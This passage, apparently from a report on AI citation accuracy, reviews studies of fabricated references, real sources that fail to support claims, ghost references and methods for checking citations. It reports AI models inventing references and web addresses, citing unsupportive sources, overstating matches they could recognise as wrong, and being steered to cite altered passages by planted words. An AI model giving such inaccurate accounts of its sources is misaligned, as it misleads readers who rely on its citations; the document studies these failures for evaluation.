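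To test for this kind of word matching, Wallat and colleagues gave Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents, questions with five retrieved passages each. They took a short phrase from a statement in the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage and asked the question again. Adding such a phrase gives the model no reason to cite the passage. Among the answers that repeated the statement, 57% cited the altered passage when the model had previously judged it relevant but not cited it, compared with 12% when the passage was chosen at random.

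Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control that counted how often the model cited the passage with nothing planted in it. The control rate was zero for retrieved passages that the model had not cited. Planting four words moved the citation for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 2.9% on web text. These rates are far below 57%, perhaps because the model was different or because Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer, not only those that repeated the original statement.

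In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan copied the words "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, which did not support it, even though the article about Ledger was still among the passages it was given.

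Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading of their results. The planted words are in the passage, so a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often each reading fits. In the Ledger case, the "according to" test favors their original reading, because a cartoon summary that ends in an unfinished phrase does not support a claim about the film. A fragment that contained the whole fact would be harder to judge.

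They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. None was measurably better than the original at resisting the planted words, and one was three points worse on web text. This is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on citations. The test could easily have missed a change of less than about seven points. The agents also worked from fixed passages, although they had been trained to search for their own.

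Van Dort and Heuss, whose experiments suggested that matching names are a main cue for citing, also tried to correct the citations of Llama 3.1 8B. When they made the components that promote citation 20% stronger, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, with a negligible effect on its answers. Weakening the components that citing depends on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations but slightly reduced the number of correct answers. The adjustment helped much less with questions that required several documents, where the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose only from 0.1% to 2.4%.

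## Cases that fall between the two failures

Marsh (2021) does not exist and Petrov (2017) does not support the claim it is cited for, so each is a clear example of one failure. Many bad citations are harder to classify. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* describes a single editorial that cited papers their supposed authors never wrote, gave the wrong authors for real articles, and included links that opened other people's work.

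### Real papers with wrong details

An answer might give the right title and journal for Okafor's trial but the wrong year, such as 2018, or the wrong coauthors. A reader who searches for the title will find the trial and can go on to the support check. The reference still partly fails the existence check, because the trial doesn't fully match the description.

How much a small error in a reference matters depends on the checker's rules. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, built software that sorts references into "real", "potential" and "hallucinated". A single field that contradicts a public record is enough for "hallucinated", so a year that is off by one gets the same label as an invented title. "Potential" covers cases a person has to settle, such as "Mike" for "Michael". They also ran the software on references that the chairs of two conferences had already identified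 as fabricated. The ones it caught had an average of 2.24 kinds of error each, so a wrong year alone is not typical of an invented reference.

Requiring every field to be right would also reject many references to real papers. In the test by Rao and Callison-Burch, search-enabled models got every field right in only 50.9% of the records they gave for real papers. Most of the errors were omissions. Of all fields, 10.1% were missing, 1.8% were invented and 1.0% came from a different paper or the wrong version of the right one.

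Sometimes only the citing author can say which paper a reference was meant to describe. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, reports that the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac learned that a dental journal had cited him, but he could not recognize the reference. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021.

A reference may describe one paper but give the DOI of another, a DOI being the permanent identifier that a publisher registers for a paper. If the title and authors match a real paper, the reader can ignore the DOI. If they match no paper, the described paper does not exist, and the working link makes this easy to miss. A program that tests only whether the link opens will accept both references. In *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, Diomidis Spinellis (2026) suggests that authors embed the official record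 for each cited DOI in their papers, so that software can compare every field. He acknowledges that this would not show whether the source supports the claim.

### Invented quotations and dead links

The citation of *Deutsch* in An's motion passes both halves of the existence check, although the quotation was invented. An said he had paraphrased, but *Deutsch* neither contained the sentence nor supported the point. His defense could work in theory if an invented quotation fairly summarized what a court decided, because the source would then support the claim even though the quotation was false.

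A source can also contain the quoted words but contradict the claim. Suppose Okafor wrote, "We expected walkers to wake less often, but they woke more often." An answer that quotes Okafor as finding "walkers to wake less often" would pass a text search.

A stale URL is an address that once worked, so the source existed at least for a time. Links go stale often enough that a dead one proves little by itself. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) cites research from 2014 which found that significant portions of the web references in scholarly papers become inaccessible over time. An archived copy shows that the page existed and lets the checker read it. Rao and colleagues counted a dead address with no archived copy as probably invented, which is reasonable for estimating a rate. But no archive holds every page, so the fair verdict on a single address of this kind is "unresolved",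 which a checker who must answer yes or no cannot give.

### Ghost references in scholarly indexes

Some papers that nobody wrote have been cited dozens of times. In December 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher who edits a journal, came across a manuscript that cited a 2021 article under his name, "Education governance and datafication". The reference was a composite, because he had published in the journal named and on all three subjects in the title but had not written the article. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes searching for the title and finding a second composite reference, dated 2022, with a different journal and Nelli Piattoeva as coauthor. They had written together before, but had not written that paper.

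The version with Piattoeva had 43 citations in Google Scholar when Tay (2025) looked into it in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. Google Scholar extracts the reference list from each paper it indexes and tries to match every entry to a document it holds. When it finds no match, it may create a record from the reference alone, labeled "citation" in front of the title. The record has a citation count but no abstract and usually no link to a text. Such records are useful for real books that exist only in print, but a paper that nobody wrote can get one too, and careless researchers who find the record may cite it and raise the count.

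Tay reports that two other indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, appear to show only references they can match to a document. If the matching is too loose, an invented reference may still add to the citation count of a real paper with a similar title.

Tay also asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the Williamson and Piattoeva paper. It replied that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake by finding the social media post that had exposed it.

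Some of the papers that cite this reference are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT. Tay takes them as proof that the weakness in Google Scholar is older than generative AI, but he also says their sources are so poor that the dates may be wrong. Another ghost reference is better evidence. The publisher Elsevier made up "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer and two coauthors, to show authors how to format a reference. *The phantom reference strikes again* (2019) reports that it had been cited more than 500 times by then.

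A ghost reference can spread by copying, but models may also produce the same reference independently because they combine the same likely authors, journals and keywords. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, a later analysis of the Williamson and Piattoeva reference, argues this, according to Digital Humanities Now's summary. Both routes could have contributed to the 43 citations.

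An entry in Google Scholar is not enough to show that a cited paper exists. The paper's text or the publisher's list of contents is better evidence. In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues distinguish discoverable papers from authentic ones. Among more than 3,200 papers on AI in education and related subjects, they found 69 with at least one reference they could not verify. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, describes a suspect reference that gave a page number in a conference volume, but no paper starts on that page. The study began with 464 suspect references and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated.

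### Real pages with poor content

A machine-written paper can pass both checks. 404 Media's *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports on a preprint that traced two invented people, "Elena Vasquez" and "Marcus Chen", through hundreds of AI-generated documents. Because the documents exist, a reference that lists these names as authors matches the byline exactly, and the text may well support the claim. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* found that Google Scholar lists such papers beside reputable research.

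This is a problem of citation validity, which neither check measures.

The page that ChatGPT offered as proof of the Williamson and Piattoeva paper is real, but it supports a false claim, like the old atlas that gives Bonn as the capital of Germany. A reader could properly say "according to this page, Williamson and Piattoeva wrote the paper".

### Right document, wrong passage

Systems that cite a particular passage in a document may choose the wrong one. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested 20 models for this error with 1,897 questions about PDFs that averaged about 40 pages. Each model had to answer and give the coordinates of a box around every paragraph, table or figure that supported the answer.

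To find out which evidence a question needed, Ma and colleagues hid one element at a time and had a strong model try to answer without it. If it failed, they counted the element as crucial. Their main measure, strict attributed accuracy (SAA), gives a response 1 or 0:

SAA = 1 if Ans ≥ 4 and (Rel ≥ 4 or Rec ≥ 0.6), otherwise 0

An AI judge scores the answer (Ans) and the relevance of the cited regions (Rel) from 0 to 5. Rec is the share of crucial elements that the model's boxes match. A box matches if the area it shares with the correct box is at least half of the total area the two cover.

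GPT-5.4 had the highest average answer score, 87.1 out of 100, but only 59.0% of its responses passed the joint test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest pass rate, 76.0%, and the best open model reached 22.5%. Badly drawn boxes accounted for only 1.0% to 5.0% of each model's failures, while citations to the wrong page or element made up 34.8% to 51.7%. The rest were wrong answers.

The models may have been able to identify more of the evidence than their coordinates showed. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (Liu, Zhang and Xiao, 2026) reports a test of six open models on 719 of the questions. When the models gave coordinates, 82% to 97% of their correct answers lacked adequate evidence, depending on the model. When they instead gave word-for-word quotations, which a search tool matched to regions of the document, the figure was 39% to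 65%.

So the format caused much of the failure, but the experiment doesn't show that the models had used the passages they quoted. For three of the six models, the search tool found more of the crucial evidence when it received only the question and the model's answer than it did with the quotations. The tool also returns a region for every quotation, so it will match an invented quotation to a plausible passage without flagging it.

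A citation to a whole document passes the support check if the evidence appears anywhere in that document. A citation to page 12 fails if the evidence is on page 30, and a reader who checks only page 12 may wrongly reject a sound claim.

### Four questions in order

These cases are easier to sort with four questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Is it the one described?
3. Do the quoted words occur in it?
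4. Does it support the claim?

The existence check covers questions 1 and 2, and the support check covers questions 3 and 4. Reporting only "failed the existence check" therefore doesn't distinguish a misdated Okafor reference from the invented Marsh reference, and reporting only "failed the support check" doesn't distinguish an invented quotation from an overstated finding.

| Case | Exists? | As described? | Quoted words present? | Supports the claim? |
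|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real paper, wrong authors or year | Yes | No | No quotation | Possibly |
| Real title, another paper's DOI | Yes | No | No quotation | Possibly, if the reader opens the titled paper |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Yes | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Dead link with an archived copy | Yes, at one time | Check the copy | Check the copy | Check the copy |
| Dead link with no copy | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
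| Ghost reference with a Google Scholar record | No | Nothing to compare | Nothing to search | Nothing to read |
| Machine-written paper | Yes | Yes | No quotation | Possibly, but it may be worthless as evidence |
| Right document, wrong passage | Yes | Yes | No quotation | The document does, but the passage does not |

The order matters because a "no" to question 1 makes the other three pointless. After a "no" to question 2 or 3, question 4 still needs an answer, and a checker who stops before it may reject a claim that has good evidence.

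### What "hallucinated" covers

Writers use "hallucinated citation" for different parts of this list. Spinellis applies it to sources that do not exist and to sources that do not support the claim. Li, Lin and Ma apply it to any reference with a demonstrably wrong field, and their software does not check whether the source supports the claim. Tay uses "ghost reference" for a work that does not exist and "citation unfaithfulness" for a real work that fails to support the claim. Ma and colleagues call a right answer with the wrong passage "attribution hallucination". Williamson uses "zombie citation" for citations to papers that were never written, but notes that the term originally meant citations to retracted papers.

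Calling every reference error a hallucination hides how serious the errors are. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested models on neurocritical care, the treatment of severe brain injuries and illnesses. GPT fabricated 27% of its references, and these made up 39% of its inaccurate ones, which implies that about 69% of its references had some error. Grok fabricated 50% of its references, and these made up 68% of its inaccurate ones, which implies an overall error rate of about 74%. The two models' overall error rates are similar, but Grok fabricated references nearly twice as often. That difference matters to clinicians, who can still find a trial if an author's name is misspelled but can learn nothing from one that never took place.

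Applying the label "hallucinated" broadly can be unfair to authors when a penalty depends on it. Li, Lin and Ma warn that their software can wrongly call a reference hallucinated, and that even a real bibliographic error is not evidence of intentional misconduct.

Using "hallucinated citation" only for fabricated references has a different drawback, since it leaves out unsupportive sources, which may be the more common failure. In the study of Colombian law, counting only nonexistent norms would have missed nearly all of the faulty citations. Under this narrow use, a company could truthfully advertise a product as having no hallucinated citations even if half of its sources were unsupportive.

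Either way, the word implies that an AI model made the mistake. But a person wrote the Van der Geer reference, and Han and colleagues point out that an unverifiable reference may come from incomplete information or a slip. A reader can usually find out whether a source exists but can rarely tell who or what invented it.

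## How often each failure occurs when models can search

Many people believe that AI models with search no longer fabricate references, and that their only bad citations are real sources that don't support the claim. Companies have encouraged this belief. In 2024, the legal publisher LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" from its AI research tool. Some researchers have drawn the same conclusion. Rao and colleagues report that SourceCheckup, a 2025 test of medical citations, concluded that models with retrieval avoid inventing web addresses.

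Models fabricate references much less often with search than without it. In some recent tests fabrication almost never occurs, but it still occurs in others, and the measured rate depends on how researchers decide that a page never existed.

### Invented web addresses

Rao and colleagues used two collections of answers. The first contains 53,090 web addresses from 23 systems' answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. The researchers analyzed ten of those systems, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which supplied 23,269 of the addresses. The second collection contains 168,021 addresses from three newer models' answers to 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields.

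A dead address counted as stale if the Wayback Machine held a saved copy and as invented if it did not. Across the ten systems, the share of addresses that were dead ranged from 5% to 18%, and the share that counted as invented ranged from 3% to 13%.

Overall, 10.7% of the addresses from deep research agents counted as invented, against 4.8% for the eight models that searched once per question. However, there were only two agents, and the pooled figure mostly reflects Google's, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses and about nine tenths of the invented ones. Its rate was 13.3%, while the same underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 4.8% with ordinary search. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than any of the four OpenAI models with ordinary search (5.4% to 8.8%). Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend the patterns of addresses it has seen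 into a new one, and that OpenAI's agent may be restricted to pages it has visited.

The larger collection doesn't show how often models invent addresses. Rao and colleagues report only its overall rate of dead links, 8.2%, without separating stale links from invented ones. They also took the addresses from the records of the search tools, not from the text of the answers. A model can't have invented an address that its search engine returned, and it may not have cited that address. The 168,021 addresses do show that search engines return many dead links to models. The share of dead links was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

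Those rates also varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude the range was wider, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. Rao and colleagues think that links to medical pages break quickly because health organizations often revise guidelines and rebuild their websites.

### What a missing archive record proves

Rao and colleagues admit that the archive is incomplete, yet they call their figures for invented addresses lower bounds. Their reasons do not establish this.

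A real page counts as invented if it has died and the archive never saved it, which inflates the figure. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this in the same footnote that calls their figures conservative. Their other reasons for calling them conservative concern addresses that blocked the checking program. They excluded pages that refused access, but when they reopened a sample of these in a real browser, 99.7% were live or merely blocked, so the exclusion hid almost no invented addresses. They also counted connection failures as dead, although 34 of 65 such addresses in the same audit were live or blocked, which inflates the figure further. Some error lowers the figure, because certain websites return an ordinary page for any address, and an invented address on such a site would pass as live. It is hard to say which errors are larger, so the figures are better read as estimates than as lower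 bounds.

A simple calculation shows how much the archive could matter. Let D be the share of a system's addresses that are dead, A the share that are dead but archived, and c the proportion of real dead pages that the archive has saved. The share of real pages that have died is then A / c, and what remains is invented:

invented = D − A / c

Rao and colleagues in effect set c to 100%. The table applies the formula to five of their systems using two lower values of c, which are only illustrations.

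| System | Dead | Dead but archived | Invented if c = 100% | If c = 80% | If c = 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% | 12.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

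The bottom of the 3–13% range is therefore uncertain. If the archive had saved only about two thirds of the real pages, OpenAI's agent might have invented no addresses, while the top of the range would hardly change. This estimate assumes that the archive covers every system's pages equally well, which may make agents look worse than they are. An agent that cites over a hundred addresses per question, as Google's did, probably includes more obscure pages, which the archive is less likely to have saved.

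The four OpenAI models with ordinary search are the best evidence that some addresses really were invented. They produced about 109 dead addresses between them, and not one had a saved copy. An incomplete archive would be expected to miss some real pages, but hardly all 109. (A tracking code added to every address could also defeat the lookup, so even this is not conclusive.)

### Fabrication in newer systems

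Most of the systems in that test date from 2025 or earlier. Later tests, though on different tasks, generally find less invention.

In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) gave three open-weight models (which anyone can download) a set of unsolved biomedical questions and ten research databases to search. Of 4,863 citations, about 35 (0.7%) had identifiers that matched no record. An initial count was more than ten times too high because it treated requests that the databases had temporarily refused as missing records. Anyone who uses a program to count dead links can make the same mistake.

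Models with a search tool also don't always use it, and when they don't, they cite from memory. In Jeong's study, GLM-5.1 invented about 15% of its identifiers, mostly clinical trial registration numbers, and described them in its output as "based on training knowledge". Another model, DeepSeek-V4, answered 31.3% of the questions in one large set without calling any tool.

In a late 2026 test, reported in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues found no invented references in their main results. They asked five tools running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to find every paper containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern. A published review had already identified 102 such papers. The tools found between 7 and 42 of them, and two of the search reports gave real papers the wrong titles. A sixth tool,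 Google's NotebookLM, named one paper that does not exist, with a DOI belonging to something else, but Al Kalbani and colleagues had excluded that run because the tool had used the review's own data.

The tools missed many papers because of paywalls and blocked websites. After the researchers logged in to a university library, one tool's total rose from 42 to 82 and another's from 15 to 79. So when the tools could not reach a paper, they generally left it out rather than making one up. The prompt encouraged this because it required evidence that the phrase appeared in each paper. A simple request for ten references on a topic does not include that requirement.

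*BizSage* (2026) describes an audit of research agents that write literature surveys. One agent invented none of its 894 citations, another invented five, and a third invented two. The agent that invented none is the one the paper introduces, so its makers had an interest in the result.

Models have also improved without search. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, asked GPT-5.5 for 20 relevant references for each of 1,000 published papers, with no access to search. At low reasoning effort, 12.4% of the references matched no record closely enough to identify a paper, compared with 6.8% at higher effort. Another 8% to 9% were possible matches. These figures are far below the 55.4% that Topaz and colleagues measured, partly because GPT-5.5 could choose which papers to cite. They are similar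 to the rates at which older search systems invented web addresses. That comparison is loose because one test counts papers and the other counts web addresses, but it suggests that search alone does not determine how often a system invents sources.

### How often real sources fail to support the claim

Reported rates are higher for unsupportive sources than for fabricated references, and they vary much more. Nelson Liu and colleagues found that about a quarter of citations in the AI search engines of 2023 did not support their sentences, and that only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations. Later studies have used different units, judges and definitions of failure, so their results do not form a trend.

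Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested the kind of legal tool that LexisNexis was advertising. They registered 202 questions and their method in advance so that they could not pick questions after seeing the answers. They put the questions to two tools from Thomson Reuters and one from LexisNexis, and graded the answers by hand. A second grader, who had not seen the first labels, regraded 48 answers and agreed 85.4% of the time.

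An answer counted as hallucinated if it was false or "misgrounded", meaning correct but citing a source that did not support it. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in slightly more than one answer in six. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, did so in a third. The range of 17% to 33% includes false answers, so it does not measure unsupportive citations alone. The rates are also per answer, and longer answers have more chances to contain an error. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

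A tool can also have a low hallucination rate because it often fails to answer. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, and about half of its other answers were hallucinated.

Many of the errors involved real authorities. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision, for the opposite of what the Court held. It also attributed a position to a court when only the defendant had taken it. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI returned a real case by someone else. The links in such answers work, but Magesh and colleagues point out that if working links were enough, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also be "hallucination-free".

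SourceCheckup measured the same thing for medical answers. Al Kalbani and colleagues report that, across seven models, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their sources. They also report that about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search were unsupported. The two figures are compatible because one unsupported statement means the whole response is not fully supported. If each statement has a 70% chance of support and an answer contains five independent statements, the chance that all five are supported is 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17%. Errors tend to cluster in the same answers, so the true share of fully supported answers would be higher, but the failure rate per answer will nearly always be higher than the rate per statement.

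*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested deep research agents built on 14 models, 11 of them closed commercial models. For those 11, 94% to 100% of the links worked, so at most about 6% had invented addresses, not counting any that happened to open a page. Between 81% and 96% of the citations led to a page on the right topic, but an AI judge found the specific facts in the source for only 39% to 77%. Claude Opus 4.5 did best and GPT-5 Mini worst.

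The method probably makes these last figures too low. The judge had to answer yes or no, and uncertain cases counted as failures. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, whether or not the model meant it to cover them. But neither choice explains the differences between models or the effect of longer searches. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links generally still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, which fits what Hirsch and colleagues saw when agents merged many pages into one summary.

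Jeong's citations appear to support their claims much more often. One AI judge, reading titles and abstracts, rated 15.9% of the real papers as not supporting the claims they were cited for, and a second judge from a different developer put the figure at 10.6%. In one case, a model reported that a Covid vaccine was about 91% effective, which is roughly correct, but gave the database number of an eye study that never mentions vaccines. However, these low rates count partial support as support. The first judge rated only 37.4% of the papers as fully supportive and 46.7% as partly supportive. If only full support counted, Jeong's result would be as bad as the worst in Onweller and colleagues' test.

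*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, describes an audit that rated about 11% of 98,020 claims as insufficiently supported. The survey also describes a study that could not collect 27.1% of the cited URLs because the pages were inaccessible, deleted or not text. Support rates usually exclude sources that could not be read.

It makes most sense to compare systems within one study, where the judge and the rules stay the same. Estimates from different studies range from a tenth to more than half, and each can be correct under its own definition. Across studies, real sources that fail to support a claim are usually more common than invented ones.

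### Overstatement in the newest models

There is less evidence about models from late 2026, but overstatement clearly persists. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked GPT-6 Astra and five other frontier systems whether anyone had already studied certain research questions. Forty of the questions came from papers a conference had just accepted, which Zyskind kept out of the search results. In 43 cases, an answer treated an older paper as a near match for the question, but a separate check found that 34 of those papers differed from the question in several important ways.

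The 79% rate should not be applied to ordinary answers. Zyskind chose the questions because nobody had answered them, so there were few true near matches to find. When a question differed from a published study in only one respect, most claims of a near match were right. The more informative result is that the same models rejected 31 of their 34 mistaken claims when asked separately to check the papers, so they could evidently recognize the mismatch even though their ordinary answers did not reflect it.

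Al Kalbani and colleagues found a similar tendency when they gave three tools 102 papers and asked them to separate those that discussed the Spanish plume from those that only mentioned it. All three tools correctly identified the 18 papers that discussed it, but they also classified between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions as discussions. A reader who follows a citation to one of those papers will find very little about the plume.

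A correct judgment may lack support even when the model has the right document. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, had three OpenAI models assess the risk of bias in 97 clinical trials, with each trial's report in the prompt. On a simplified scale, the models agreed with human reviewers 90% to 98% of the time, but an AI judge found support in the report for only 60% to 65% of their assessments. The judge saw only five short passages per assessment, so it must have missed some evidence, and the study tested assessments rather than citations. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that accurate answers are well sourced.

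### Comparison with human scholarship

Human authors also misdescribe the work they cite, and they cite pages that later disappear. Rao and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found more than 70% of the web addresses in the *Harvard Law Review*, and half of those in US Supreme Court opinions, no longer led to the material originally cited. Those figures are far above the dead-link rates of AI systems, but many of the addresses were years old. The AI answers were recent, so their dead links are harder to explain by age.

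Models can also repeat people's errors about what a source says. The 1968 paper that first described the Spanish plume defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. Several later papers in the collection call the plume itself warm and moist, and one of the AI-written reviews repeated the mistake. A citation to one of those later papers would pass a support check, even though the paper misreports the original.

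People still seem better at matching a claim to its source. In a 2024 test called CiteME, which Rao and colleagues summarize, experts and models read an excerpt from a scientific paper and had to identify the work it cited. Experts succeeded about 70% of the time, models without tools 4% to 18%, and the best model with search tools 35%. A later system that checked its guesses against retrieved papers reached 68%. The test measures skill at a deliberate task, not how often working authors, who may be tired or copying from one another, attach the wrong source.

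### Combining the two rates

The share of citations that are sound is the share that exist multiplied by the share of existing sources that support their claims. Suppose a search-augmented model gives 100 citations, 95% of its sources exist, and 75% of those support the claim, which is close to the 2023 figure for AI search engines. Then:

- 5 citations are fabricated
- about 24 are real but unsupportive (95 × 0.25)
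- about 71 are sound (95 × 0.75)

About 83% of the roughly 29 failures are unsupportive sources. In general, if a share e of cited sources exist and a share s of those support their claims, unsupportive sources make up e(1 − s) / (1 − es) of all failures.

| Case | Exist | Support, if they exist | Sound | Unsupportive share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing from memory (illustrative) | 45% | 75% | 34% | 17% |
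| Google's agent, with support assumed | 87% | 75% | 65% | 63% |
| Search-augmented model (illustrative) | 95% | 75% | 71% | 83% |
| Jeong's three models, first judge | 99.3% | 84.1% | 84% | 96% |

Unsupportive sources outnumber fabricated ones when e, the share of sources that exist, is greater than 1 / (2 − s), where s is the share of existing sources that support the claim. If s is 75%, e must be above 80%. Every system tested by Rao and colleagues is above 80%, even using their highest estimate of fabrication.

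In the search-augmented example, someone who checks only whether links open would find and remove the 5 fabricated citations. About 24 of the remaining 95, or a quarter, would still fail a support check even though their links open.

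## How a person checks existence and support

Finding the 24 or so unsupportive sources in that example would require reading all 95 that exist, which takes much longer than opening their links. To see why, suppose a chatbot cites the invented sleep researcher Haddad in this sentence: "Evening walks do not harm sleep, even just before bed (Haddad, 2020), so there is no need to get up early to exercise." The reference gives a title, "Evening Walking and Sleep Quality in Adults", a journal and a DOI.

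### The existence check

The quickest first step is to open the DOI, which takes seconds. If it leads to a publisher's page with the same title, authors, journal and year as the reference, the paper exists. A paywall rarely prevents this check, because publishers usually show a paper's title, authors and abstract to everyone.

A failed link proves little, because the page may have moved or the site may block some visitors. Tay got a "page not found" error from a reference in Undermind, an academic search tool, and attributed it to a faulty record in the tool's index. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, describes an AI report that correctly put the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a dead link. The researchers found no copy in the Wayback Machine and concluded that the page had never existed. That is likely but not certain,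 because the archive is incomplete. The claim was true either way, so a reader would have been wrong to reject it because of the link.

A working link may open a different paper, so the reader still has to compare the page with the reference. If the two don't match, or the link is dead, the next step is to search for the title in more than one place. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests for evidence summaries*, pairs of librarians independently searched for each reference in PubMed (an index of biomedical papers), Google, Google Scholar and the journals' own websites.

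A single failed search is weak evidence that a reference is fabricated, so several searches are necessary. *Testing Our Foundations* looked up 904 references to computing-education venues in one index, Semantic Scholar, and got no title match for 239 of them. It then searched repeatedly by hand, and called a reference hallucinated only if it found no such paper and could show that some of the reference's details were fabricated. It confirmed only 30 hallucinated references in total, so at least 209 of the 239 failed searches (87%) did not lead to a confirmed fake.

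In Tay's small test, the checking service flagged seven references, and he found a real work behind every one. Some papers had changed title between versions. Others had no DOI in the record or the wrong first author, and one title had lost a word, so that "Cite Unseen" became "Unseen". A search can also make a fabricated reference look real if Google Scholar returns a ghost reference. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which examined 2,950 papers on language technology, counted a search as finding nothing if it returned only the paper containing the reference.

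The reader's last step is to compare the authors, venue and year with the record and decide how much disagreement to tolerate. *CiteAudit* rejects a reference for one clear mismatch. *HalluCitation Matters* requires at least two mismatches among details such as the title, authors, venue and page numbers, because the researchers preferred missing some fakes to wrongly accusing authors. Under this rule, a reference with the right title and venue but invented authors could pass.

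Some references remain unresolved after these checks, and putting them in another category distorts the count. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, a test on questions about gum disease, one specialist checked whether each citation existed and supported the claim. The worst of the three grades covered fabricated, unrelated and inaccessible sources. All three are useless to a reader who needs the evidence now, but the reader can't tell from the total how many sources the models invented.

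### The support check

If the DOI opens Haddad's paper and every detail matches, the reader then has to work out which part of the chatbot's sentence the paper is meant to support.

Yifan He and colleagues, in *Understanding before verifying*, set out rules for deciding which text a citation covers when they annotated 1,444 citations in library and information science. By default, a citation covers the clause or clauses just before it. The checker includes earlier text only if the claim makes no sense without it, for instance to find out who "they" are. The citation does not cover examples, comparisons or conclusions that the citing author added. Haddad therefore has to support "Evening walks do not harm sleep, even just before bed", while the advice about getting up early is the chatbot's own and has no citation.

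He and colleagues then rewrite the claim as a sentence about the source: "The study found that evening walks do not harm sleep and that this is true even just before bed." This makes it easier to see that Haddad has to support two separate points. AI answers often make this step harder by putting one citation at the end of a long passage, so the reader can't tell how many sentences it covers.

Next, the reader needs the full text. An abstract is often enough to reject a source on the wrong subject. According to the University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It*, chemistry students at the university found that only 58% of the authentic references they got from chatbots were relevant to their essays. But an abstract may leave out the detail that decides whether a source on the right subject supports the claim. Haddad's abstract might report only that evening walks made no difference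 to sleep, which supports the first point but does not address the second.

In a test by He and colleagues, classifiers trained to judge the citations averaged 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 when given evidence that annotators had selected from the full papers, and 0.44 when given only the abstracts. This is some evidence that the full text helps. People may do better with an abstract than those classifiers did, but they can't judge what it omits, so a reader who can't get past the paywall has to leave the check unfinished.

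The third step is to find the relevant passages. The annotators selected an average of 7.27 sentences from the cited paper for each claim. Some were redundant, so a reader may not need them all, but the important one can be hard to find. For example, if Haddad's methods section says that participants "completed the session by 19:00" and another paragraph gives their usual bedtime as 22:00, a search for "before bed" will find neither passage.

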